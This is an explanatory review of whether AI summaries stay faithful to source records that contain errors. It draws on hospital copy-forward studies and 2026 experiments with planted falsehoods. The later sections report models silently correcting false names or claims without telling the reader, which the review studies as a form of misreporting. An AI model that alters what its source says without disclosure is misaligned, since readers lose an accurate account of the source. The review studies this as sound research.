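# Faithfulness of AI summaries when the source records are unreliable

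## What does it mean to be faithful to a source that is wrong?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now summarise news articles, case files, email archives and hospital patient notes. Researchers judge these summaries largely by their *faithfulness*. A summary is faithful if the documents given to the model support every claim in it. Faithfulness is different from *factuality*, which requires the claims to be true, whatever the documents contain.

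When the documents are right, a faithful summary is also factual. But real documents are often wrong, because people mistype, facts go out of date, and busy staff paste old passages into new files without rereading them. A summary can match such documents word for word and still mislead whoever relies on it.

### Supported and true

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguished faithfulness from factuality using BBC news articles and one-sentence summaries of them written by several models. They call any part of a summary that the input document does not support a *hallucination*. One article concerned Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model called his likely rival, Sadiq Khan, a former mayor, which misrepresents material in the article (an "intrinsic" hallucination).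 Another wrote of a "Nigel Goldsmith", a first name not in the article (an "extrinsic" one). A third added that the election was in 2016, which is true but still a hallucination because the article gave no year. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on whether a summary may contain such true additions, but favoured allowing them where they improve the summary.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, give an example of a false source, a student essay that says Confucius was a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A model summarising the essay calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. This is *silent correction*, in which the model replaces a statement in the source with one its training favours, without telling the reader. The summary describes Confucius correctly but misreports what the student wrote, which is a problem if the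 reader is the teacher who has to mark the essay.

These cases fill a two-by-two table.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| The documents support the claim | Zac Goldsmith will run for mayor of London (the article supports this) | Confucius was a US philosopher (the essay supports this) |
| The documents do not support the claim | Confucius was Chinese (the essay contradicts this) | Nigel Goldsmith is the new mayor (the article does not support this) |

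The top-right cell is the troublesome one when summarising unreliable records. A claim belongs there when the model repeats a *source error*, meaning a false, outdated or misleadingly incomplete statement already in the documents. The resulting *inherited error* is not a hallucination, because the documents support it. All claims in the bottom row are hallucinations, including the true ones.

There was a decent reason to check whether claims were supported and ignore whether they were true. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues examined were erroneous, so with the models of 2020, "unsupported" was a good proxy for "false". Support is also easy to check, since the check requires only the documents. But the proxy works only if the documents are true, an assumption built into the formal definitions.

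Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write both criteria as formulas. Let $R$ be a reference text and $c$ any claim in the model's answer. The symbol $\models$ means "supports", and a value of 1 marks the answer as a hallucination:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \text{ if some } c \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \text{ if some } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and untrue}$$

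They designed these for quiz-style questions with short reference answers, where the usual problem is a correct answer that adds a true detail; $y_{\text{faith}}$ penalises that detail and $y_{\text{fact}}$ doesn't. If $R$ is the Confucius essay, a summary that repeats its error gets $y_{\text{faith}} = 0$ and $y_{\text{fact}} = 1$, as it should. But a summary that correctly describes Confucius as Chinese gets a 1 on both, because it contradicts $R$ and half of the factuality formula still treats the reference as correct.

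*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) classifies each sentence of a summary by whether the source document $D$ supports it, contradicts it, or supports it only with help from outside knowledge $E$. A sentence counts as fabricated if $D$ does not contradict it and $D$ and $E$ together do not support it. The paper explicitly assumes that $D$ and $E$ never contradict each other, and its test set excludes self-contradictory documents. The scheme needs these restrictions because, in classical logic, a contradictory set of statements implies every statement. If $D$ conflicted with $E$, the two together would support every sentence, so none could count as fabricated. If $D$ contradicted itself, it would support every sentence on its own.

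### A patient whose heparin stopped on day 3

Hospital records routinely break that assumption. In an invented example, a patient recovering from surgery receives heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots and raises the risk of bleeding. On day 3 a wound starts to bleed and the doctor stops the drug. Nurses record every dose in a drug administration log as they give it. The doctors write a note each morning and save time by *copy-forward*, which means reusing text from an earlier note.

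| Day | Drug administration log | Doctor's note |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Heparin given | "Continue heparin" |
| 3 | Last dose in the morning; order stopped in the afternoon | "Continue heparin" (written before the stop) |
| 4, 5, 6 | No heparin | "Continue heparin" (copied) |

The nurses' log records the stop, but none of the notes mention it. Because the nurses kept the log independently of the notes, it can serve as a *reference standard*, the evidence used to decide what is true.

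In *Copy and Paste*, published on PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, Hersh (2007) discusses the real case of a 77-year-old woman with ovarian cancer. The intern who admitted her wrote that she would receive heparin to prevent clots, but nobody ordered it. An intern on the next team pasted the plan into a new note, the same note went into the record on four consecutive days, and a resident and an attending physician cosigned it. She went home without receiving a dose. A careful review of the medication record revealed the omission only after she returned two days later with a clot in her lung. Any faithful summary of those notes would have wrongly listed her as receiving heparin.

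### Duplicated, stale, wrong

The line "continue heparin" has more than one defect, and the defects need different remedies. Penev, Buchanan and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments*, list the corresponding qualities of a good record: uniqueness (no duplicates), currency (the entry represents the patient's state at the time of interest) and correctness (no errors). Of the 26 studies they reviewed, 14 assessed correctness, 7 currency and only 1 uniqueness. That one counted duplicate patient records, not sentences that staff had copied from note to note.

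A duplicated line can still be true, but counting every copy is misleading, because three notes with the same line look like three observations when there was only one. The remedy is to find the original and count it once.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a study of conflicting web pages, distinguishes statements that have become outdated from statements that were never true, because a good answer treats them differently. If old and new pages disagree about the number of known exoplanets, the system should use the newest figure and may mention that older ones exist. If a page has the wrong release date for a television series, which comparing the pages' ages would not reveal, the system should disregard it and rely on verified sources.

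They also don't help when a statement in a medical record was wrong from the start. PSNet's *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety* recounts the case of a patient with a history of "PE", which clinicians took to mean pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. Years earlier the letters had stood for "physical examination". The false diagnosis then went from note to note, as PSNet's *Sloppy and Paste* describes, so the newest note was as wrong as the oldest. The patient had an unnecessary CT scan to look for a "recurrence".

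Copying also turns outdated statements into wrong ones. The instruction "continue heparin" was correct on day 2, and if it had stayed only in that day's note, the date would have shown that it was old. Once a doctor pastes it into the day 5 note, it is wrong but looks current. Using the latest document then means using the wrong instruction. The same thing happens to whole medication lists. In *Following the (e-)Medication List From Pre-Admission to After Discharge at Norwegian Hospitals*, a clinical pharmacist explained that doctors short of information sometimes copy the list from the patient's last admission, which can lead to patients receiving the wrong drugs.

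### How the text reaches the model

To summarise a set of documents, a program puts them in a model's input with an instruction. The model then writes the summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes which tokens are likely to come next from the input, what it has written so far and its *parametric knowledge*, which is whatever it learned in training. No step in this procedure checks a sentence against the world. Training can supply the nationality of Confucius but not what a nurse gave one patient on a Tuesday, so a model that corrects "continue heparin" is guessing unless the log is in its input.

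There is often too much text to give the model all at once. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) fetches documents for a query and has the model answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) presented it as a way to combine the knowledge stored in a model's parameters with an outside store of text. In a typical set-up, Cattan and colleagues cut each web page into overlapping passages of 512 tokens and convert the passages and the query into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meaning close together. The program then keeps the passages whose embeddings best match the query's.

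*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of giving a model a patient's history. The histories averaged 29.5 hospital admissions, or about 35,000 tokens. Models received the whole history, the most recent part that fitted a fixed budget, the chunks most similar to the question, short facts extracted beforehand by another model, or a mix of chunks and facts. One extracted fact was that doctors were withholding a patient's Coumadin, another drug against clots, because a tube site might bleed. The history shows that the drug was restarted six days later. The extracted fact keeps its original date, so a reader can see that it has expired.

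None of these methods selects passages by whether they are true. Similarity measures whether a passage is about heparin, so three copied lines about heparin match the question "Is the patient on heparin?" about equally well. Those lines may rank highest, while the log, a table of drug names and times, ranks lower or is in a system not connected to the search. A recency rule does no better, because it takes day 6 first, then day 5, then day 4, and can run out of room before it reaches the record that heparin was stopped.

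### Five summaries of one record

Suppose a model now summarises the patient's stay. It can treat the copied line in five ways.

| What the model does | What the summary contains | Check against the notes alone | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | "Heparin continues." | Pass | False |
| Silently corrects | "Heparin stopped on day 3." | Fail | True |
| Flags | "Notes for days 4 to 6 have heparin continuing, but the drug log has no dose after day 3." | Fail | True |
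| Omits | Nothing about heparin | Pass | No claim to judge |
| Invents | "Warfarin replaced heparin on day 5." | Fail | False |

The check in the third column is common. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes a representative prompt in its appendix for an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's output. The judge receives the source document and one sentence of the summary. It must label the sentence faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and unfaithful when in doubt. With the five notes as the source, "Heparin continues" passes easily. The correction fails because it contradicts the notes. The flag fails because its second half mentions a log that does not appear in the notes. The omission passes because there is no sentence to examine.

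So the check catches the invented claim, as intended. But it also approves the dangerously false summary and rejects both summaries that would have told the reader the drug had been stopped.

A wider search for evidence doesn't necessarily help. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) notes that earlier work commonly verified claims only against the source document, and by default it also checks them against web pages. That would help with the Confucius example, but no web page covers this patient's heparin, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere in the hospital. Even if the judge is given the log along with the notes, one document directly supports "Heparin continues" and another contradicts it. The prompt has a rule for each situation but none for both at once.

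*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness more generously, counting a model as faithful if it follows its input or openly states where it does not. The paper sorts outputs into eight types and accepts two: a summary that reports the source's claim unmodified, and one that also adds a separate, explicit disclaimer. Flagging therefore passes, provided the summary keeps its doubts separate from what the notes say. Silent correction is close to the paper's worst type, "silent inversion", in which the summary reverses the source's claim without telling the reader. Repetition still passes, because the definition concerns honesty with the reader about the source, and a model that repeats "continue heparin" has reported the notes honestly.

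Li and colleagues sort summaries into cruder categories that a program can assign by searching for words: the summary contains only the false item, only the true one, both, or neither. The "both" category would include a summary that carefully flags the discrepancy, but also a muddled one that says in one sentence that heparin is continuing and in the next that it was stopped. How often models do each of these things, and which they ought to do, are questions for experiment.

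### From the bedside to the reader

The summary comes late in a chain that runs from an event to a record, to the retrieved text, to the summary, and to a reader. An error can enter at any link.

Errors can enter a record when someone first writes it down. For *Lost in transcription*, researchers filmed surgical ward rounds and compared what was said with the written notes. On one round, someone gave the previous day's output as 100 mL from a patient's stomach tube and 20 mL from the abdominal drain, but the written figures were 600 mL and 280 mL. If the note is the only remaining record, no later comparison of documents can recover the right figures.

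Copy-forward then copies statements from earlier notes into later ones without their *provenance*, meaning who first recorded them, when, and from what observation. The heparin error enters at this stage. Retrieval comes next and can omit the log or the one note that disagrees with the others.

The model then writes the summary, and it can invent or omit information. It can also confuse kinds of statement, for example by turning the instruction "Continue heparin" into "Heparin continues", a claim about what is happening to the patient. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for a tool that summarises hospital records, leaves distinguishing ordered drugs from administered and discontinued ones to future work, and recommends that a summary indicate uncertainty where it can't determine a drug's status. A faithfulness check examines only this step. It compares the summary with the text the model received,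 so it counts any earlier errors in that text as support.

At the end of the chain, the doctor reads "Heparin continues" in the summary, perhaps with a citation to the note for day 6. The citation is accurate, since the note does contain that line. To discover that heparin had been stopped, the doctor would have to open the drug log, which the summary was meant to spare them.

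## How much of a medical record is copied, and how often is it wrong?

The heparin notes are fictional, but real ones look much like them. Researchers who measured repetition in American hospitals found that roughly half the text in clinical notes repeats something already in the patient's record. Repeated text can still be correct and useful. A penicillin allergy recorded on day 1 still applies on day 6, so a doctor who copies it forward helps the next reader.

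A computer can count repeated text using only the notes, so studies of repetition cover up to 100 million notes. Studies that check notes against events usually cover fewer than two hundred, because counting errors requires a person with independent evidence of what happened.

### Three ways to measure copying

The simplest method looks for runs of identical words. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) applied it to all 104 million notes that staff of the Penn Medicine hospitals and clinics wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. A program checked every run of ten consecutive words in each note and marked all ten as duplicates if the same run had already appeared in the patient's record. Runs of that length rarely match by chance. By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates.

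The share rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% for those written in 2020. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because the collection begins in January 2015 and the first notes had few earlier ones to match.

A second method, sequence alignment, lines up two texts and finds the words they share in the same order, skipping inserted or deleted words. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* (Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad, 2013) gives an example with two versions of a sentence about a patient with abdominal pain and gallbladder inflammation, which differ only in the position of the word "acute". The versions share 100% of their words but score 73% by alignment.

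*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) used alignment to compare each outpatient note at an academic medical centre in Oregon with the last one the same author had written about the same patient. The median overlap rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018, and the median note grew from 401 words to 642. Because each note was compared with only one earlier note, the starting date of the collection matters less here.

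The third method uses logs of how text was entered, rather than comparing texts. Epic, a widely used record system, logs whether each character in a note was typed or dictated, pasted, or inserted automatically from a template. Wang, Khanna and Najafi used such logs to study 23,630 hospital notes by 460 clinicians in *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017). According to a summary by the patient-safety organisation ECRI (2017), clinicians had typed 18% of the text in a typical note and copied 46%, and the software had imported the other 36%.

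The same behaviour can count as copying under one method and not under another.

| What the doctor does | Ten-word window, all earlier notes | Alignment with the author's last note | Character log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes in yesterday's plan unchanged | Duplicate | Duplicate | Copied |
| Pastes it in and changes every tenth word | New | 90% duplicate | About 90% copied |
| Retypes it word for word | Duplicate | Duplicate | Typed |
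| Lets a template insert the same drug list as last time | Duplicate | Duplicate | Templated |
| Pastes a paragraph from a colleague's note | Duplicate | New | Copied |
| Pastes in a scan report that no earlier note contains | New | New | Copied |

The second row is an extreme case, in which the edits leave no run of ten words intact. The last row is a routine case; *How original characterizing the source of text in progress notes*, an abstract on hospital notes, gives imaging results as an example of copied text. None of the three methods detects paraphrased text, so Steinkamp and colleagues think their 50.1% is probably too low.

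In the Oregon data for 2018, Rule and colleagues found from the logs that clinicians had copied only 14.7% of the text, yet the median note shared 58.8% of its words with the one before. Templates probably explain the difference. They supplied 55.9% of the text, and a template tends to insert the same headings and stock phrases at every visit.

Earlier estimates range even more widely. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2017) lists figures from 9% to 78%, but the two extremes measure different things. The lowest is the share of notes containing a copied run of at least 40 words, and the highest is the share of redundant text in sign-out notes, which doctors write for the colleague taking over. Zhang and colleagues found that 68% of sentences in hospital notes and 61% in outpatient notes added nothing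 new of clinical relevance. To check their program, they had four medical students mark the new information by hand. The students agreed with one another only 68% of the time, so what counts as new is partly a matter of judgement.

Notes about the same patient repeat more text than medical vocabulary can explain. Cohen and colleagues found an average overlap of 29% between notes about the same patient and 2.9% between notes about different patients, even though all the patients shared a chronic condition.

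"Half the record is copied" is therefore a fair summary if "copied" means "repeated". The share of text that somebody pasted is around half in hospital notes and much lower in the Oregon clinics.

### Copied text checked against the drug log

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, measured copying and then checked the copied text for errors. They began with logs from the Epic record system for 60,127 daily notes, written in one intensive-care unit between 2017 and 2022. Residents, doctors in specialist training, did most of the writing. Their median note had 10,690 characters, or about three and a half single-spaced pages per patient per day. The median for the attending physicians who supervise them was 1,922 characters.

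The copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. The notes also grew 21% longer. The copied share of attending physicians' notes did not change.

For the error check, Grattan and colleagues randomly selected 180 residents' notes from 2022, 15 from each month. They excluded seven because the patient had left the unit that day, leaving 173. One reviewer read the copied text in each note, with the typed and templated text masked, and compared it where possible with the drug administration record, laboratory results, radiology reports, specialists' recommendations or signed orders. A mismatch with anything from the 24 hours before the author's final revision counted as an error.

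All 173 notes contained copied text, and the copied text had at least one error in 149 of them (86%). The reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note.

| Type of error | Definition | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The note leaves out something that was done | The plan doesn't mention ampicillin, which the patient had on order every four hours | 320 |
| Commission | The note gives a different action from the one taken | "Holding quetiapine", while the patient was still receiving it | 143 |
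| Temporal | The note describes a situation that has since changed | "Stopping dobutamine", after doctors had restarted it | 58 |

Of the errors, 450 were in the assessment and plan, where doctors write what they think is wrong with the patient and what they intend to do. The other 71 were in the review of imaging.

The 86% figure doesn't show that copying caused the errors, because the reviewer checked only copied text and there is no error rate for typed text to compare it with. A resident who types a plan from scratch can also forget the ampicillin. The masking may also have inflated the count of omissions, because the reviewer couldn't see drugs that the resident had typed in.

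Grattan and colleagues couldn't verify what patients had said about their symptoms, so they must have missed some errors. They may also have overcounted errors where a doctor placed an order shortly after signing the note. Only one person judged the notes, which all came from one unit of one hospital.

Grattan and colleagues found no relation between the share of copied text in a note and its number of omissions or errors of commission. Notes with more copied text should contain more errors if copying produced most of them. Only temporal errors rose with the copied share, and only weakly, with a correlation of 0.22 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. These errors also rose slightly with the number of days the patient had been in hospital (0.15). Both results make sense, since copied text can go out of date as the patient's condition changes.

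But the line between commission and temporal errors is blurry. In one note, the resident had copied "No new imaging" from two days earlier, although the patient had since had two scans. Grattan and colleagues count this as commission, even though the statement looks outdated. They also count as commission a note to continue heparin when the drug record shows it had been stopped. Outdated statements therefore probably outnumber the 58 temporal errors, and the link between copying and outdated text depends on how one reviewer sorted the cases.

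*Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021) reports less alarming findings from general medical wards at two teaching hospitals in Washington state. Repetition was high there too, with a median similarity of 66% between a note and the previous day's. Physicians reviewed pairs of consecutive notes with the repeated text highlighted and rated how much that text could mislead readers. They saw some risk, usually minimal, in 23 of 88 pairs in one set of reviews and 5 of 29 in another, and rated none as a major risk. In a typical low-risk example, a line saying that surgeons would operate "today" was copied into the note for the day after the operation.

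One study found errors in 86% of notes and the other found risk in about one in five, partly because they counted different things. Payne's physicians rated the danger of what the repeated text said, whereas Grattan's reviewer counted every mismatch with the reference standard, however trivial, including omissions. Intensive-care patients' conditions also change faster. Excluding omissions doesn't remove the difference, because Grattan and colleagues found 201 errors of the other two kinds in 173 notes. Some of the difference may arise because reading notes side by side is a weak test, since a copied error matches the original.

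Neither result justifies treating repeated text as false. On the wards in Payne's study, most of each note was repeated text, and the physicians had no concerns about roughly four in five pairs.

### Errors that nobody copied

A record can also be wrong when it is first written. The cleanest way to test this is to use actors as patients, because they follow a known script. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which trained actors visited 36 physicians unannounced and secretly recorded the audio. Across 105 visits, the physicians' notes left out 455 findings and contained 181 false ones.

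Weiner and colleagues filmed 49 visits by real patients to clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Nearly half the notes included information that reviewers expected to find in the transcript but did not. Some of it may have been true, since a doctor can notice a limp without mentioning it. The reviewers gave the notes their highest average mark, 4.6 out of 5, for internal consistency, which suggests that consistency is poor evidence that a note matches the visit.

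*Lost in transcription* measured accuracy for individual statements by comparing written notes with film of 135 surgical ward rounds. During the rounds, the teams made 1,230 points that a senior clinician judged important to the patient's care. The notes had 67.6% of these points right and 4.1% wrong, and left out the remaining 28.3%. The most accurate intern recorded 88.9% of the important points correctly, and the least accurate 35.5%. Everyone knew they were being filmed, so unobserved notes may well be worse.

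Templates create a different problem by adding text that describes work nobody did. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, had observers follow nine emergency-medicine residents through 180 patient encounters. The residents believed the study was about how they spent their time. Their notes recorded questions about symptoms in as many as 14 body systems, but audio recordings confirmed only 38.5% of these. The confirmed share rose to 54.2% when Berdahl and colleagues ignored a stock phrase saying that all other systems were negative.

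For physical examinations, observers confirmed 53.2% of the entries they could check. The unsupported entries were concentrated in the examinations least relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers saw only 6 of the 33 ear, nose and throat examinations recorded in the notes, but 52 of the 55 examinations of the abdomen or genitals. A doctor reading such a note can guess which parts are boilerplate, but nothing in the text marks them.

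Patients also find errors in their records. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, 2020) surveyed patients of three US health systems that let them read their doctors' notes online. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those called it serious. Over a quarter of the mistakes that patients described as very serious concerned a diagnosis, 14% concerned a drug or an allergy, and 6.5% involved notes that belonged to somebody else.

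These are patients' perceptions, and only 21.7% of those invited replied. People who had found a mistake may have been more likely to reply. The share reporting a mistake also rose with the number of notes read, from 10% of those who had read one to 27% of those who had read four or more. Other surveys have found lower rates. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access* cites one in which 17% of 8,648 patients and parents identified an error, and in *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 12.4% of 210 patients did. Some reported errors are disagreements with the doctor, and others concern spelling, which Bell and colleagues told patients not to count.

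These studies can't be combined into a single error rate, because one counts notes, another counts statements and a third counts patients. But in every study that counted both omissions and false statements, omissions were more common. The ratio was about seven to one on the ward rounds, five to two in the visits by actors, and eight to five in the intensive-care notes, even with temporal errors counted as false statements. A summary that faithfully follows such notes will more often lack something important than say something untrue.

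### Why clinicians copy

*Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann et al., 2017) systematically reviewed surveys in which 66% to 90% of clinicians reported copying text. In one large survey, a quarter of physicians agreed that copying makes a note more likely to lead to a mistake in a patient's care, but 82% wanted to keep the copy function.

Steinkamp and colleagues blame the design of electronic records, which imitate the paper chart by giving every visit and every author a separate document. The team has no shared page to keep up to date, so if a doctor wants an important fact to stay visible, the practical way is to copy it into the newest note. Physicians, nurses and therapists all copied text, and 45.9% of the duplicate text came from a note by another author.

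Steinkamp and colleagues also argue that a ban on copying would scatter the facts over many more documents. Notes of telephone calls contain little repetition, but each adds only 42 new words on average, so a reader has to open about a dozen to find 500 new words. Hospital admission notes average 798 new words each. Steinkamp and colleagues would prefer a single document that the whole team edits, with a history of every change. The history would also preserve the source of each statement, which is lost when text is copied.

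Clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (Corby, Ash and colleagues, 2025) said copying saved time and helped teams keep track of a patient's care. One called it "a survival mechanism", and another thought trainees couldn't manage without it. Some also said that pasting in a radiologist's report avoids the mistakes that retyping or dictating it can introduce. That argument is good for laboratory values and scan reports, which don't change once issued, but much weaker for a treatment plan, which may be out of date within hours.

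All 22 interviewees also said that copying can put errors into notes, and some admitted forgetting to update what they had pasted. Several felt uneasy about copying but saw no other way to meet their hospital's documentation requirements. The 22 were volunteers at a single institution, so their views may not be typical. Payment rules add to the pressure they describe. As Berdahl and colleagues recount, the US government began tying doctors' payments to their documentation in 1995, which rewards long, complete-looking notes.

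People who copy a passage often don't check it, though the defence of copying assumes they do. In a survey of 143 dermatology residents, included in a review by Tsou and colleagues, 83% said they had copied a previous author's account of a patient's history without confirming its accuracy.

### Evidence of harm to patients

Individual cases show that copying can contribute to serious harm. Besides the patient who never received her heparin, Tsou and colleagues describe a man whose emergency doctors had found an irregular heartbeat and told him to get a stress test. His own doctor failed to diagnose heart disease and pasted the same assessment into the notes of 12 visits over two years. The man died of a heart attack, and the doctor was found liable. In another case, an infant with a fever had recently been to a country where tuberculosis is common, but the first note recorded no exposure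 to it. Later notes repeated this error for two weeks, until the child arrived at an emergency department with tuberculous meningitis, which left lasting damage.

Cases like these can't show how often such harm happens, and there is little evidence on that. Tsou and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2015 and found only two studies that related copying to clinical outcomes.

The first study examined 212,165 primary-care visits and identified 190 diagnostic errors. In 7.4% of these errors, the practitioner had pasted earlier notes into the new one, and in 35.7% of that subset, a copying mistake contributed to the error. Copying mistakes therefore contributed to 2.6% of the diagnostic errors, or about 5 of the 190. PSNet's article on copying and patient safety reports that the study attributed more than 35% of the diagnostic errors to copying. That figure seems to be the share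 of the subset, mistaken for the share of all 190 errors, and it makes the problem look over ten times larger.

In the second study, of patients with diabetes, more frequent counselling about diet and exercise was associated with faster control of blood sugar when doctors had written new notes about it, but not when the notes were copied. The most likely explanation is that some of the copied sentences described conversations that never took place. If so, the study shows that a copied sentence is weak evidence that the event it describes happened, which matters to anyone summarising the record, but it doesn't show that the copying itself hurt anyone.

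Tsou and colleagues also reviewed 12 safety reports about copying that hospitals had submitted between 2013 and 2015. The incidents included laboratory results pasted into the wrong patient's chart, but none involved serious harm. Voluntary reports surely miss many incidents, so the lack of serious harm in these 12 is only mildly reassuring.

Newer work hasn't settled whether copying harms patients. Grattan and colleagues cite studies that associate heavy duplication with hospital readmissions and hospital-acquired infections. But this association could arise even if copying were harmless, because sicker patients stay longer and accumulate more notes to copy from. Steinkamp and colleagues found more duplication in larger records. Grattan and colleagues also cite evidence that a ban on copying reduced readmissions, but say that bans have not been a lasting solution. They did not assess whether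 any of the 521 errors in their own study affected a patient.

One reason so little harm is visible may be that other records keep the mistake from affecting care. Nurses generally give drugs according to the orders, so a wrong line in a doctor's note need not change what the patient receives. This protection fails when people rely on the note without checking, as they did when nobody ordered the heparin. It can also fail when a doctor reads a summary instead of the original. One patient in the survey by Bell and colleagues reported that a physician had read only the summary of a pathology report, which listed two cancerous lymph nodes, while the detailed report listed three. The difference changed the stage of the cancer and the treatment options.

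## Do models repeat, correct or flag an error in the source, and which should they do?

In two experiments from 2026, researchers planted false statements in documents and recorded what models did with them. Both teams found that models sometimes silently correct the errors, mostly on familiar subjects. Familiarity matters for hospital summaries because a model has almost no information about a particular patient beyond the records.

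### False names in Wikipedia texts

Li and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced the names of people, places and other entities with false ones. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a plausible substitute of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. In the other, Li and colleagues took the embedding $v$ of the true name and added random noise:

$$\hat{v} = v + \alpha\delta, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

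The number $\alpha$, normally 0.1, set the strength of the noise. The false name was the word whose embedding was closest to $\hat{v}$. A little noise might replace Einstein with Bohr, another physicist, and more noise might replace him with Neumann.

Eight models from OpenAI and Meta then summarised the texts. A program searched each summary for both names and counted a silent correction if it found only the true one.

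| Model | Noise: % of all false names corrected | Noise: % of names mentioned | GPT-4o substitutes: % of all | GPT-4o substitutes: % of names mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.7 | 41 | 3.5 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9 | 33 | 2.5 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 32 | 2.1 | 10 |
| Llama 8B | 4.8 | 20 | 1.9 | 6 |
| o1 | 3.9 | 25 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Llama 3B | 2.8 | 13 | 1.5 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 19 | 1.5 | 8 |
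| Llama 1B | 1.9 | 6 | 1.5 | 5 |

The columns headed "all" give the published rates, which look small because a summary has no room for most of the names in an article, and the models left out 68% to 85% of them. The columns headed "mentioned" give the same corrections as a share of the names that appeared in the summary, whether true or altered. By that measure, when GPT-4o mentioned a name that the noise had altered, it gave only the true name about a third of the time.

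Models corrected GPT-4o's substitutes much less often than those made by the noise method. The noise method reduces a multi-word name to a single word, which probably made the text odder and the error easier to notice.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models correct more, and the noise results for the Llama family support this. GPT-4o also corrected about twice as often as the smaller GPT-4o-mini. But o4-mini, another small model, had the highest correction rate of all. It is also one of two models in the test trained to reason before answering, so its result is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that such models are more resistant to the problem.

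The task also mattered. When Li and colleagues asked for a rephrasing, which keeps more of the text than a summary, GPT-4o's correction rate for noise-altered names rose to 10.5%, while o1's fell to 0.5%. They also asked multiple-choice questions offering the true and false names. GPT-4o chose the false name, the one in the document, only 67% of the time when GPT-4o had generated it and 54% when it came from noise. The true name was always option A, so a bias toward the first option may partly explain these results.

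GPT-4o's summaries corrected names near the start of a text more often than later ones, but much of the difference is due to omission, since a summary rarely mentions names from the end of an article. The correction rate was 11.8% for names in the first quarter of a text, 2.4% in the middle half and 1.0% in the last quarter. It was 20.5% for names central to the text's theme. Li and colleagues suggest that models pay more attention to the beginning, or that Wikipedia puts the important facts there. Among names that the summaries did mention, the rates from first quarter to last were 41%, 31% and 21%. The same calculation for GPT-4o's rephrasings gives 22%, 24% and 21%, which shows no trend.

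When Li and colleagues excluded names that occurred more than once, the rate for the first quarter with GPT-4o's substitutes fell from 4.4% to 1.7%. They describe altering a name's first appearance, so later mentions may have kept the true name. The model could then have copied it from them without recalling anything from training.

To find out how corrections arise, Li and colleagues examined the rare summaries that contained both names. They identified three mechanisms:

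- **Error correction.** The model sets the true name against the false one. Given a text in which Kilimanjaro is the world's highest mountain, it writes that Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest.
- **Coreference and homonym mixing.** The model loses track of which names refer to the same thing. A sentence about George Washington acquires a remark about the city of Washington.
- **Conflation.** The model merges separate facts. A text in which Leonardo DiCaprio starred in a film and Brad Pitt won an award becomes a summary in which both starred in an award-winning film.

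GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each mechanism appeared, on a scale from 0 to 5. In its own summaries of the noise-altered texts, error correction scored 2.1 and the other two about 1.1. In GPT-4o's summaries, error correction and conflation both scored 1.0. So some of what the program counts as correction may be conflation that happens to produce the right name. The Everest sentence doesn't properly flag the error either, because a reader would assume that the original text made the contrast.

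A short instruction to use only the given text, not knowledge from training, roughly halved the rate of silent correction. For GPT-4.1 on noise-altered texts, the rate fell from over 5% to under 2.5%.

### The same document with a true or a false claim

Zahraei and colleagues tested what happens when a document's main point is false, rather than a name, which is often incidental to the text. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each about 264 words long and in the style of an institutional research announcement. The two documents in a pair are identical except for the central claim, which is presented as the conclusion of a large study. In the "confirming" document, the claim agrees with what models generally treat as true, for example that infants should sleep on their backs. In the "opposing" document, the claim contradicts this, stating for example that infants should sleep on their stomachs.

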